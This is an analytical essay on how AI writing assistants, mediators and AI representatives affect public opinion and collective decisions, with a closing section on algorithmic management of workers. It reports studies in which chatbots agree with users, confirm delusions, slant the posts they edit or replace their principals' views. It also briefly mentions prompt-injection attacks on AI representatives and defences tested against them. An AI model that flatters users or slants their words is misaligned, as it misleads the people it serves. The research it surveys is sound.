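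Researchers had built a bias into all these assistants, except perhaps Bhat's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT without an added bias. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their opinion on political propositions as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. One of the three models turned one of these inputs into a new paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected her view. Other people then judged both paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

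When writers used AI, their political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and they seemed 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more alike. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure seemed about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already sounded sure gained less than three points. The distortion was largest when the model had only a rating or bullet points, but it persisted when the model had the whole paragraph and only rewrote it.

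Writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet they edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. This makes it harder to call the AI's changes "distortion", because the study by Röttger and colleagues compared how readers saw the two texts and did not compare either text with the writer's real opinion. If someone writes timidly about a view she holds firmly, the AI's version may be more accurate. The study also did not measure whether using the assistant changed what writers believed.

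The distortion is hard to remove. Pop-up warnings changed neither how often people edited nor which text they preferred. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance lowered the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be chance. The researchers then had software generate several drafts and pick the one it predicted would distort the writer's stance least. This cut the added extremity to 3.4 points, but the text also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers liked. As a result, writers preferred the AI's text 49% of the time, down from 59%, which gives a company competing for users little reason to use this method.

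Readers respond to the changes AI makes to people's writing. On average, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points more than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed the impression the writer made, and there was no difference when it had changed that impression little.

AI mediators might read paragraphs that an AI assistant helped write. If the assistant has made a resident who is torn between medical need and family ties sound certain, the Habermas Machine will probably predict a firmer preference than she has. None of these studies tested an assistant and a mediator together.

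### What people hand over in ordinary use

Experiments show what can happen under conditions that researchers set up, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. One of its illustrations involves a collective decision. Someone who wants to protect a forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to draft one, and the draft does not reflect her position.

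A transcript rarely reveals what its writer truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives these rates for severe cases:

| Form | Example of a severe case | Rate |
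|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the AI for moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each form were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The researchers also found signs that people had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it so. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, an assumption Sharma and colleagues consider conservative, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for reality distortion.

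Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, where much political talk presumably falls, and less than 1% of those about software development. The AI most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. Users often sought this out, and they gave such conversations more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs stayed satisfied.

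Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in the conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users or in what users chose to report.

The study relies on a model's ratings, which the researchers checked against human ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The worst cases they describe involve imagined persecution and messages to romantic partners, not policy issues such as housing or taxes. The study is better evidence that people defer to chatbots on questions of value than that this deference has changed any policy.

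### How small edits could move a whole group

If an assistant makes supporters and opponents equally more extreme, a group's average opinion stays roughly the same, but a slant in one direction shifts the average. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested for such a slant in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine language models human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and told them to turn an argument into a post or improve an existing post while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

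In the test on existing posts, Google's Gemma 3 still moved texts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Other models mostly did the same. The main analysis left out edits that reversed a post's position, since few people would publish a text that contradicts their views. The remaining shifts are therefore ones a writer could easily accept.

Some of the slant may be a matter of tone. Röttger's readers found AI-assisted writers friendlier and more optimistic, and software that scores opinions could rate a cheerful text as a supportive one. That would help explain why the slant went in the same direction on nearly every topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues partly address this by giving the models ideological viewpoints to adopt. The slant then changed as expected, and a conservative viewpoint weakened or even reversed the slant in favour of abortion.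 This suggests that their scale measures political stance to some extent, but human readers would be a better test. Eight of the nine models are also open models that anybody can download, which may not be the ones most people use.

To work out what these edits might do to a population, the researchers adapted a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an innate opinion, which never changes, and a current opinion, which she updates in rounds:

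new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions after the AI has altered them.

The letter λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness, the weight a person gives to her innate opinion. At 1 she would ignore everybody, and at 0 she would simply adopt what she reads. "Neighbours" are the people who influence her, and the average may give some of them more weight than others. In the simplest version, the AI alters each opinion like this:

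altered opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν.

Here m is fidelity, the weight the writer's own opinion keeps after the AI's edit. The neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged. The AI pulls all other opinions towards this point.

Suppose the care-home city asks whether people with family nearby should get priority. The average opinion is 0.4, slightly against. Stubbornness is 0.3, fidelity is 0.8 and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. If the AI edits everyone's posts once, the average becomes 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the one-off bias is 0.08.

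People read the edited posts and update their opinions, so the new average is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.456. They then write from this slightly warmer opinion, and the AI raises it again, to about 0.525. The average is 0.487 after the second round and 0.505, just past the midpoint, after the third. It settles at about 0.53.

If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence in total as she receives, a formula gives the whole shift at once:

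total shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off bias.

In the example, this is 0.7 ÷ 0.44 × 0.08, or about 0.13. Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.4.

If the average opinion rose from 0.4 to 0.53, a majority of residents could still be against. For example, the average would be 0.53 if 60% of residents stood at 0.35 and 40% at 0.8. A council that reads averages would then wrongly think the city had changed sides.

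Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and 1.7 million follower links, with alterations estimated from Gemma's actual edits. In the simulation, when 60% of users let the AI edit every post, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The researchers chose the users' starting opinions and stubbornness, and assumed a rule for how users influence one another. Nobody has observed this amplification on a real platform.

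The multiplier can also make the shift seem more alarming than it is. In the formula, raising fidelity to 0.95 and lowering stubbornness to 0.1 gives a multiplier of 6.2. The one-off bias is then only 0.02, so the total shift is 0.12, about the same as in the care-home example.

### How stubborn people are

Much depends on a number that the researchers assumed. The table keeps the rest of the care-home example fixed and varies only stubbornness.

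| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

The group dampens the AI's bias instead of amplifying it when stubbornness is above about 0.44. The average crosses the midpoint only if stubbornness is below 0.375. Friedkin and Johnsen's model has performed well in experiments with small groups and on real-world data, but those results don't establish how stubborn social media users are about any particular question.

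How stubbornly people hold their opinions probably varies by topic. Most adults have held a view on abortion for years, but few have ever thought about how to rank applicants for care homes, so most have no settled view to defend. Public consultations often ask about unfamiliar topics like this. But people also post less about them, so fewer AI-edited opinions reach their neighbours.

In the persuasion experiments, people who moved 13 points after one conversation had mostly drifted back within months. This partly supports the model, which predicts a similar return for someone with a fixed innate opinion once the influence stops. If the city's residents in the example stopped using the AI, the gap between 0.53 and 0.4 would shrink by 30% each round. The shift could last longer if the AI also shaped innate opinions, for example among young people meeting a question for the first time, or if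 edited posts became training data for later AI models.

### One instruction on X

The slant in the editing tests was apparently accidental, but a platform can also introduce slant through its instructions to a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues found an example in X's "Explain this post" button, which asks the chatbot Grok to give context for someone else's post. X has published the button's instructions, so the researchers could reproduce the feature. They generated five explanations for each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Each explanation contained three claims, and another model classified each of the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

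Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it, while more than half of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive and 4% were opposed. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

They then removed the feature's four guidelines one at a time. One was an instruction for Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". This instruction added about 20 of the 24 points, and the slant that remained without it was too small to distinguish from chance.

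Removing the guideline is a more convincing test than the overall comparison. Pro-life and pro-choice posts may differ in how much factual context they invite, which could produce a gap even without bias in Grok. But the posts stayed the same when the guideline was removed, so their differences cannot explain why most of the gap disappeared. The audit covers only one topic and posts from 2016, and it did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

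### Whether rival systems cancel out

There is little sign so far that the biases of AI systems offset each other when people use different ones for writing assistance. Röttger's three models came from competing companies, yet no two produced significant distortions in opposite directions. Tsirtsis's models also showed similar slants on most topics, possibly because their developers trained them on much of the same internet text.

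Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to abortion, but the X audit shows that a platform can push the other way, since Grok's explanations leaned pro-life. In the care-home example, suppose half the residents use an AI with a neutral point of 0.8 and the other half use one with a neutral point of 0.2. If everyone reads everyone's posts, the average moves only from 0.4 to about 0.43. If each half reads only its own side's posts, one half settles at 0.53 and the other at 0.34, so the city is now more divided even though the overall average is still 0.43.

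Two campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might cancel out each other's influence. Hackenburg and colleagues can't confirm this from their experiments, because they gave each participant only one chatbot arguing one side. They point out that even if the campaigns did cancel out, the companies supplying the chatbots would gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Which effect is larger depends on who gets access to the best models and on what terms, which the experiments do not address.

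### When the claims are true

If a chatbot changes someone's mind by telling her true things, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. She knows more than before, and much of the political advocacy the chatbot might replace is selective or misleading. In Hackenburg's experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. Whether participants thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Someone who hears only true claims may end up with a better belief, but false claims would apparently have moved her just as far, so she depends on whoever builds and instructs the model to keep its claims true.

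It is important to know why the number of claims matters, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that they can't tell from their data. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that a particular listener cares about. In both cases, people are responding to reasons. But listeners might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, and then thirty trivial facts would persuade them more than one decisive fact. Opinions that people form with little thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effects did not fade faster than those of the human persuaders, which is mild evidence that listeners weren't just responding to length.

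A one-sided selection of true claims can also mislead people. A chatbot could give a resident ten accurate facts about how living far from family harms people in care, and none about what happens to those who wait longer because others went first. Her neighbours may tell her what the chatbot left out, but not if they all rely on the same model. Changing what people want, rather than what they believe about the facts, may also wrong them, even if nobody tells them anything false.

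### What European law covers

According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, slanted AI text is mostly legal in the European Union because the relevant rules target other things, such as falsehood, illegal content and systems built to influence elections.

Their paper wrongly describes the EU's AI Act as not yet in force. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

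The timing mistake does not undermine their reading of what the Act requires. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted edits. Providers of the largest models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that a biased rewording would count as one. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, but an assistant that polishes posts has no such stated purpose. The duties for high-risk systems, including those built for elections, have also been delayed.

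The Digital Services Act is already binding and may have more force. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that judges might not count slanted edits as such a risk, since the edits are neither false nor a clear violation of rights. This may be too pessimistic, because content can affect civic discourse without being false. But a regulator would need evidence that the slant changes what people think or how they vote, and so far the population-level evidence comes from a simulation.

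The AI Act also requires some publishers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The writers in Röttger's study could review every paragraph but left more than three-quarters unchanged. Wider labelling might not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Labels also don't show which way the AI shifted the text, which readers would need to know to correct for the shift.

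## AI representatives that deliberate or vote for people

An AI mediator can condense a thousand opinions in minutes, but people still have to write those opinions, read the drafts and criticise them, and few have the time. An AI representative takes part on behalf of one person, its principal, who may not know that the discussion is happening. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that little information now passes between citizens and the politicians they elect, and that software acting for each citizen could change this. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) considers using such representatives for people who abstain, to correct the results of elections with low turnout.

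In the care-home city, a woman who works nights could use an AI representative to influence how the council ranks applicants without attending a meeting. Whether that influence is really hers depends on how the software learns her views, how accurately it guesses the ones she never mentioned, and whether she would notice a mistake.

### From an interview to a ballot

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives take part in discussions for their users. The software first interviews the user and saves what it considers worth keeping in a "memory", a plain text document that it uses in every later discussion. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which it judges the memory sufficient. If the user sends it to a particular discussion, it first interviews her about that topic.

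The representative then writes a short opinion in her name. It can read everyone else's opinions, but it never talks to the other representatives. If it finds an important position missing, it can propose its own group statement. It also ranks all the proposed statements, and the website picks a winner from the rankings by the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses.

A discussion has no fixed end, so new statements keep arriving after people's representatives have voted. The website inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking. If the night worker's representative has ranked four schemes and somebody adds a fifth, the fifth goes into third place on her ballot. Until her representative next visits the discussion, her ballot contains a preference that neither of them expressed.

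She can edit her representative's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the website then redoes the count. A weekly email shows her its recent action that another model rated most likely to misrepresent her. But correcting the memory changes only what her representative does next, so if it has already misstated her view in twelve similar discussions, she has to find and fix all twelve herself.

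Only eight of the 91 people whose representatives had submitted an opinion through the website's own software had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or they may never have looked at them. I would not take the lack of revisions as approval, because the writers in Röttger's study edited fewer than a quarter of the AI's paragraphs even with the text in front of them.

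Some evidence suggests that the representatives replace their users' views with the model's. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same four words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and varied opinions can still be wrong, but the pattern suggests that a general interview gives the software too little information about a specific question.

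The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. The website's own method best matched the representatives' opinions, but its statements were vague. Asking a single model to be specific produced statements that were more useful to a policymaker but matched the opinions less well. AI models did all the judging in this comparison, using the opinions and profiles stored on the website. Nobody asked the users whether they recognised their views in the winning statement.

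### Representatives that divide a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI representatives debate policy. Each one interviews the person it represents about the topic, then joins a group chat, where it sends one message per round. A separate model, the Policy Writer, drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

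The researchers first tried this with simulated people, whom a language model had invented and then played. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the representatives agreed at the earliest opportunity every time. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which somebody has to lose.

They measured a principal's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted:

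similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between wanted and final shares).

Suppose the night worker wants 40% of a care budget for new places, 30% for home care, 20% for relatives and 10% for transport, and the group settles on 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Two shares differ by 10 points each, so the similarity is 90.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, principals gained influence when they told their representatives to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Representatives also did better when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and those running on Mistral Large did worst. In a second experiment, which used only Google's models, the final budget was 6.2 points closer to a principal's wishes when her representative took part. Each extra ten words per message brought it another 0.36 points closer, so going from 5 words to 100 brought it about 3.4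 points closer, more than half the benefit of being represented at all.

Next, 746 people in the United States each tried three processes in random order. They spoke in the chat themselves, sent an AI representative, and were interviewed by a single AI that wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with a representative and 6.1 with the single AI. In their summary, the researchers report that representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and people speaking for themselves, which matches the results of a longer questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, representatives closed about 53% of the gap. People rated speaking for themselves and being represented as about equally fair.

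Participants generally agreed that their representatives had stated their opinions accurately, but one felt that hers had been "steamrolled". Compared with speaking for themselves, people liked being represented more when their representatives were less cooperative. If people learn this, they will all have reason to make their representatives pushier, and those who do it best will have an advantage. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

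The other members of each group were AI characters, so the experiment can't show how people would feel about losing a budget dispute to AI representatives of their real neighbours. The accuracy ratings are also the participants' own impressions. A stricter test would compare a representative's choices with those made by the person it represents in the same situation.

### How well a model predicts its principal

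*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports an early test of whether language models can predict people's political choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and three others were right about 70% of the time.

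The models were mostly more accurate than a simple rule that predicts people will choose the proposals of the candidate on their own side. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that was not his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. But the models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and graduates better than people without degrees. Some also changed their answers when the order of the two options was switched. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that the technology was not ready for deployment, though the models they used are long out of date.

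In this test, the models were given a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and politics but none of that volunteer's choices, so they were predicting what someone with those traits would want. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested whether more personal data improves such predictions. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, which had taken people nearly two and a half hours, and compared this "digital twin" with the person on 164 new outcomes in 19 studies.

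| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. It was 0.20, which is weak but better than with demographics alone. The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. The twins matched educated, richer and politically moderate people better than others.

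Two earlier studies reported accuracies of 85% and 88% after dividing the model's raw accuracy by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The raw accuracy in the second study was 72%. Dividing this way is reasonable, since no model can predict people's answers better than people reproduce them, but neither adjusted figure means much without a comparison to a model given only demographic information.

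The twins are not much more reliable for estimating averages. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation away from the human average, roughly the error from asking ten people at random. A council that wants to know what residents think on average may therefore learn as much from asking ten random residents as from thousands of twins. The Brazilian data are more encouraging when very few people have answered. The answers of 13 volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267, and adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. The benefit shrank with larger samples.

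None of these accuracy tests included anyone trying to manipulate the representative. Representatives read text written by strangers, and some of it could contain instructions meant to hijack them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using opinions from a British experiment. Their success depended on the balance of opinions and the attacker's rhetoric. The work also tested defences, including software that detects the hidden instructions. A representative that perfectly predicts a person's survey answers could still fail to represent them in a discussion if someone attacks it.

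### Errors that disappear in the total

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative by its effect on the group. Its words may differ from those of the person it represents in ways that don't matter, but the decision should turn out as well, by the members' own preferences, as if that person had taken part. The researchers trained models to stand in for members of small groups using the Habermas Machine, and report that this is feasible.

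This standard makes sense for the group but can hide many errors about individuals. Suppose 100 residents vote on the care-home question. Eighty want to rank applicants by medical need, and 20 want to put people with family nearby first. Software that votes for them gets 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority wrong, so it casts 8 majority votes for the minority's scheme and 6 minority votes for the majority's. The result is 78 to 22. Each side's total is off by only two, but 14 people's votes went to the scheme they oppose, and the error rate was three times as high for the minority.

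The right scheme wins, so these representatives pass the group test under majority voting. The council would have no reason to suspect a problem unless it checked individual votes.

The errors can also decide the outcome. In a hypothetical vote, 60 residents without degrees want priority for people with family nearby, and 40 graduates want priority for medical need. If the predictor is right for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, it counts 42 + 4 = 46 votes for family and 54 for need, so the smaller side wins. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* reports that ordinary majority voting can be much more vulnerable to such errors than other voting methods.

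### Representing yesterday's opinion

Deliberative democrats argue that people should discuss a question because discussion can change their minds. This objection applies even to an AI representative that predicts a person's views perfectly. The night worker may have told her representative in May that families should come first. At a meeting in June, she might have heard from a man who has waited two years for a place because he has no family, and changed her view. Her representative can read the man's story, but it can't change her mind for her. It can either vote for the view she gave in May, in which case no one has been persuaded, or switch sides and vote for an opinion she has never held.

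Some of the switching may be due to model bias rather than good arguments. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own leanings as they debated. AI representatives could therefore reach a consensus that reflects the model more than the people they speak for.

People who send representatives may still reconsider their views a little. In the experiment with 746 participants, people's preferred budgets changed by 15.4 points on average when they spoke for themselves and by 13.9 when a representative spoke for them. The difference is surprisingly small, perhaps because the interview alone makes people think. But no group just answered the same question twice, so some of the change in both cases may be ordinary inconsistency. Low and colleagues raise this objection themselves and say they can't yet tell whether Habermolt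 changes its users' minds.

The best reply is that most people take no part in most decisions. Without a representative, the night worker would usually have no say, and an opinion from May is better than none. I find this persuasive for people who would otherwise be absent, provided the software has asked them about the actual question. It is a weaker argument for replacing meetings, because some people who would have come might send software instead. A council that hears from 200 residents also knows that thousands are missing, whereas thousands of inaccurate representatives would look like high turnout.

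### Whether people want to delegate

The Collective Intelligence Project has repeatedly asked people in its international Global Dialogues surveys whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 38% agreed in the sixth round, in August 2025. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed.

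The Project's *Democracy and AI* gives a higher figure, saying that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This is probably a mix-up, because the report quoted in CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37% as the share who think AI could make better decisions.

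People can also think AI would do better than politicians without wanting it to decide. When the ninth round asked how they would prefer their community to make decisions, 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, while 8.4% preferred to leave the decision to another person and 3.7% to an AI. Only 9.5% would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place, though 26.6% would let one represent their arguments. In the sixth round, around eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings. An AI representative that joins discussions unprompted does not ask permission first.

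The respondents came from an online survey platform, and 67% were under 35, so they are probably more used to AI than most people. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a similar pattern in the UK and Japan, where people accept AI as a tool for members of parliament but resist letting it make the decisions. There is also a little evidence from how people vote. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, a candidate who ran as an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022, according to Gudiño and colleagues. The drop is weak evidence against giving each resident an AI representative, because an AI mayor would be a single AI governing the whole city.

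The ninth round also asked what keeps people from having a say in community decisions. For 48.7%, one main reason was that their view would not change anything. An AI representative would save these people time, but the council would be no more likely to act on what they think. More people seemed to want help taking part themselves. 77.2% said they would be more likely to join in if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household.

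## Machine decisions carried out by managers at work

Unlike a resident who ignores a council's consultation, an employee who ignores her rota will probably lose her job. Software already makes or shapes many such binding decisions, and a manager often passes its output on to workers. Algorithmic management is software that partly or fully does a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

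The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists 15 uses of algorithmic management tools. Instruction tools set shifts, hand out tasks and assign clients. Monitoring tools record data such as working time, speed, location or the tone of phone calls. Evaluation tools set targets, rank workers on leaderboards, and reward or penalise them. Some of these tools use AI, but others only collect data or apply fixed rules.

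### From a timecard to a warning

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and labels an employee chronically absent when she is on protected leave. Suppose the woman who works nights is a carer in one of the city's care homes, and this happens to her. She takes two weeks off to look after her father, as the law allows, and the clock-in system records ten missed shifts. An evaluation tool deducts five points for each, so her score falls from 95 to 45. The software drafts a warning for anyone below 60, and her manager signs hers. The rota tool then offers the most popular shifts to carers with high scores, and she loses the nights she used to work.

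Her manager could have stepped in at every stage, but each time she had a reason not to.

| Stage | What the manager could do | What discourages her |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Mark the missed shifts as leave | Leave records are in another system |
| Scoring | Question the deduction or the threshold | Head office or the supplier set both |
| Warning | Check the file and talk to the carer | She has thirty drafts to sign, and must explain in writing why she rejects one |
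| New rota | Give the carer her shifts back | One change disrupts everyone else's shifts |

The manager also has to think about blame. She can blame the software if she signs a mistaken warning, but she alone is responsible if she cancels a justified one and the carer keeps missing shifts.

### What managers report

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The table shows the share whose firms use each kind of tool.

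| | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries range from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. American firms also use more tools at once, and over three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses.

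These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as a user even if its software only records working hours. Desmarais reports in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* that a study for the European Commission found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made. That is probably closer to the share of workplaces where something like the carer's warning could happen. Firms are also more cautious about using software to punish than to reward. Across the OECD's six countries, 14% of firms use it to sanction poor performance and 23% use it to reward good performance.

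In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the tools had improved their own decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. But nearly two-thirds of those who use the tools had at least one concern. The most common were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), difficulty following the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). A manager who can't follow the logic of a score can hardly explain it to the carer or tell when it is wrong.

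The reported improvement is hard to interpret because the managers rated their own decisions. A manager who gets a clear number quickly may feel surer of a decision even if it is no better. American managers commonly think the tools reduce bias, while European and Japanese managers more often see no change or an increase.

### What workers report

Workers describe the same kinds of tools less favourably. *Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024) surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. They reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about losing their jobs. Swedish warehouse workers under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and less trust between themselves and their employer.

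A survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, found that 75% of workers faced constant time tracking and about two-thirds had their communications and screens monitored. These figures seem to come from people who find work through online platforms, whom software supervises unusually closely, though CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), which reports them, presents them as a picture of European working life.

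Managers and workers may both be reporting accurately. The OECD surveyed managers across whole economies, while the Nordic researchers surveyed union members, many of them in closely monitored work. The two groups also answered different questions. A tool can help a manager make faster and better-informed decisions while making the day more stressful for the staff it measures. Managers and workers may also know different things about a tool. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms said they consulted workers about these systems, but TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* points out that they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in making this point.

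In the Nordic survey, the harms were much smaller where staff had influence and management decisions were transparent, and in some of these Norwegian workplaces there were none. This doesn't prove that consultation prevents harm, because employers who listen to their staff probably treat them better in other ways too. Milanez (2025), *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, adds some support from a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives negotiated the design of a new tool. They were able to agree on one that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. Nobody then used the tool, so the experiment measured only what the participants expected.

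### When a manager's review helps

Human review is supposed to catch cases like the carer's, but it fails if the manager defers to the score. Consult's reviewers and the writers in Röttger's study changed only about a quarter of what the machine gave them, although making changes took little effort. But neither group was judging employees. A manager may take more care because someone's job is at stake, or less because rejecting the output makes extra work for her.

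How often people override a machine also doesn't show whether they override it in the right cases. Suppose the software marks 100 carers as chronically absent and is wrong about 20 of them. The table compares three managers.

| How the manager reviews | Wrong warnings she stops | Justified warnings she cancels | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the timecards | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Checks leave records and talks to the carer | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 13 |
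| Follows her instinct | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 30 |

The manager who rereads the timecards does not improve the result, because they contain the same error as the score. The second, who checks leave records, improves it because she has information the software lacked. The third overrides the software nearly as often as the second but makes the result worse if every mistake counts the same. If a wrong warning is three times as bad as a missed one, she does slightly better than the software alone: her weighted error total is 58, against 60 for the software. Whether review helps therefore depends partly on a value judgement, which accuracy figures cannot settle, about how much worse it is to punish an innocent worker than to miss a real problem.

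Officials who approve a machine's recommendations about citizens face much the same problem, although the citizens cannot change employer.

### Why head office may take over the decision

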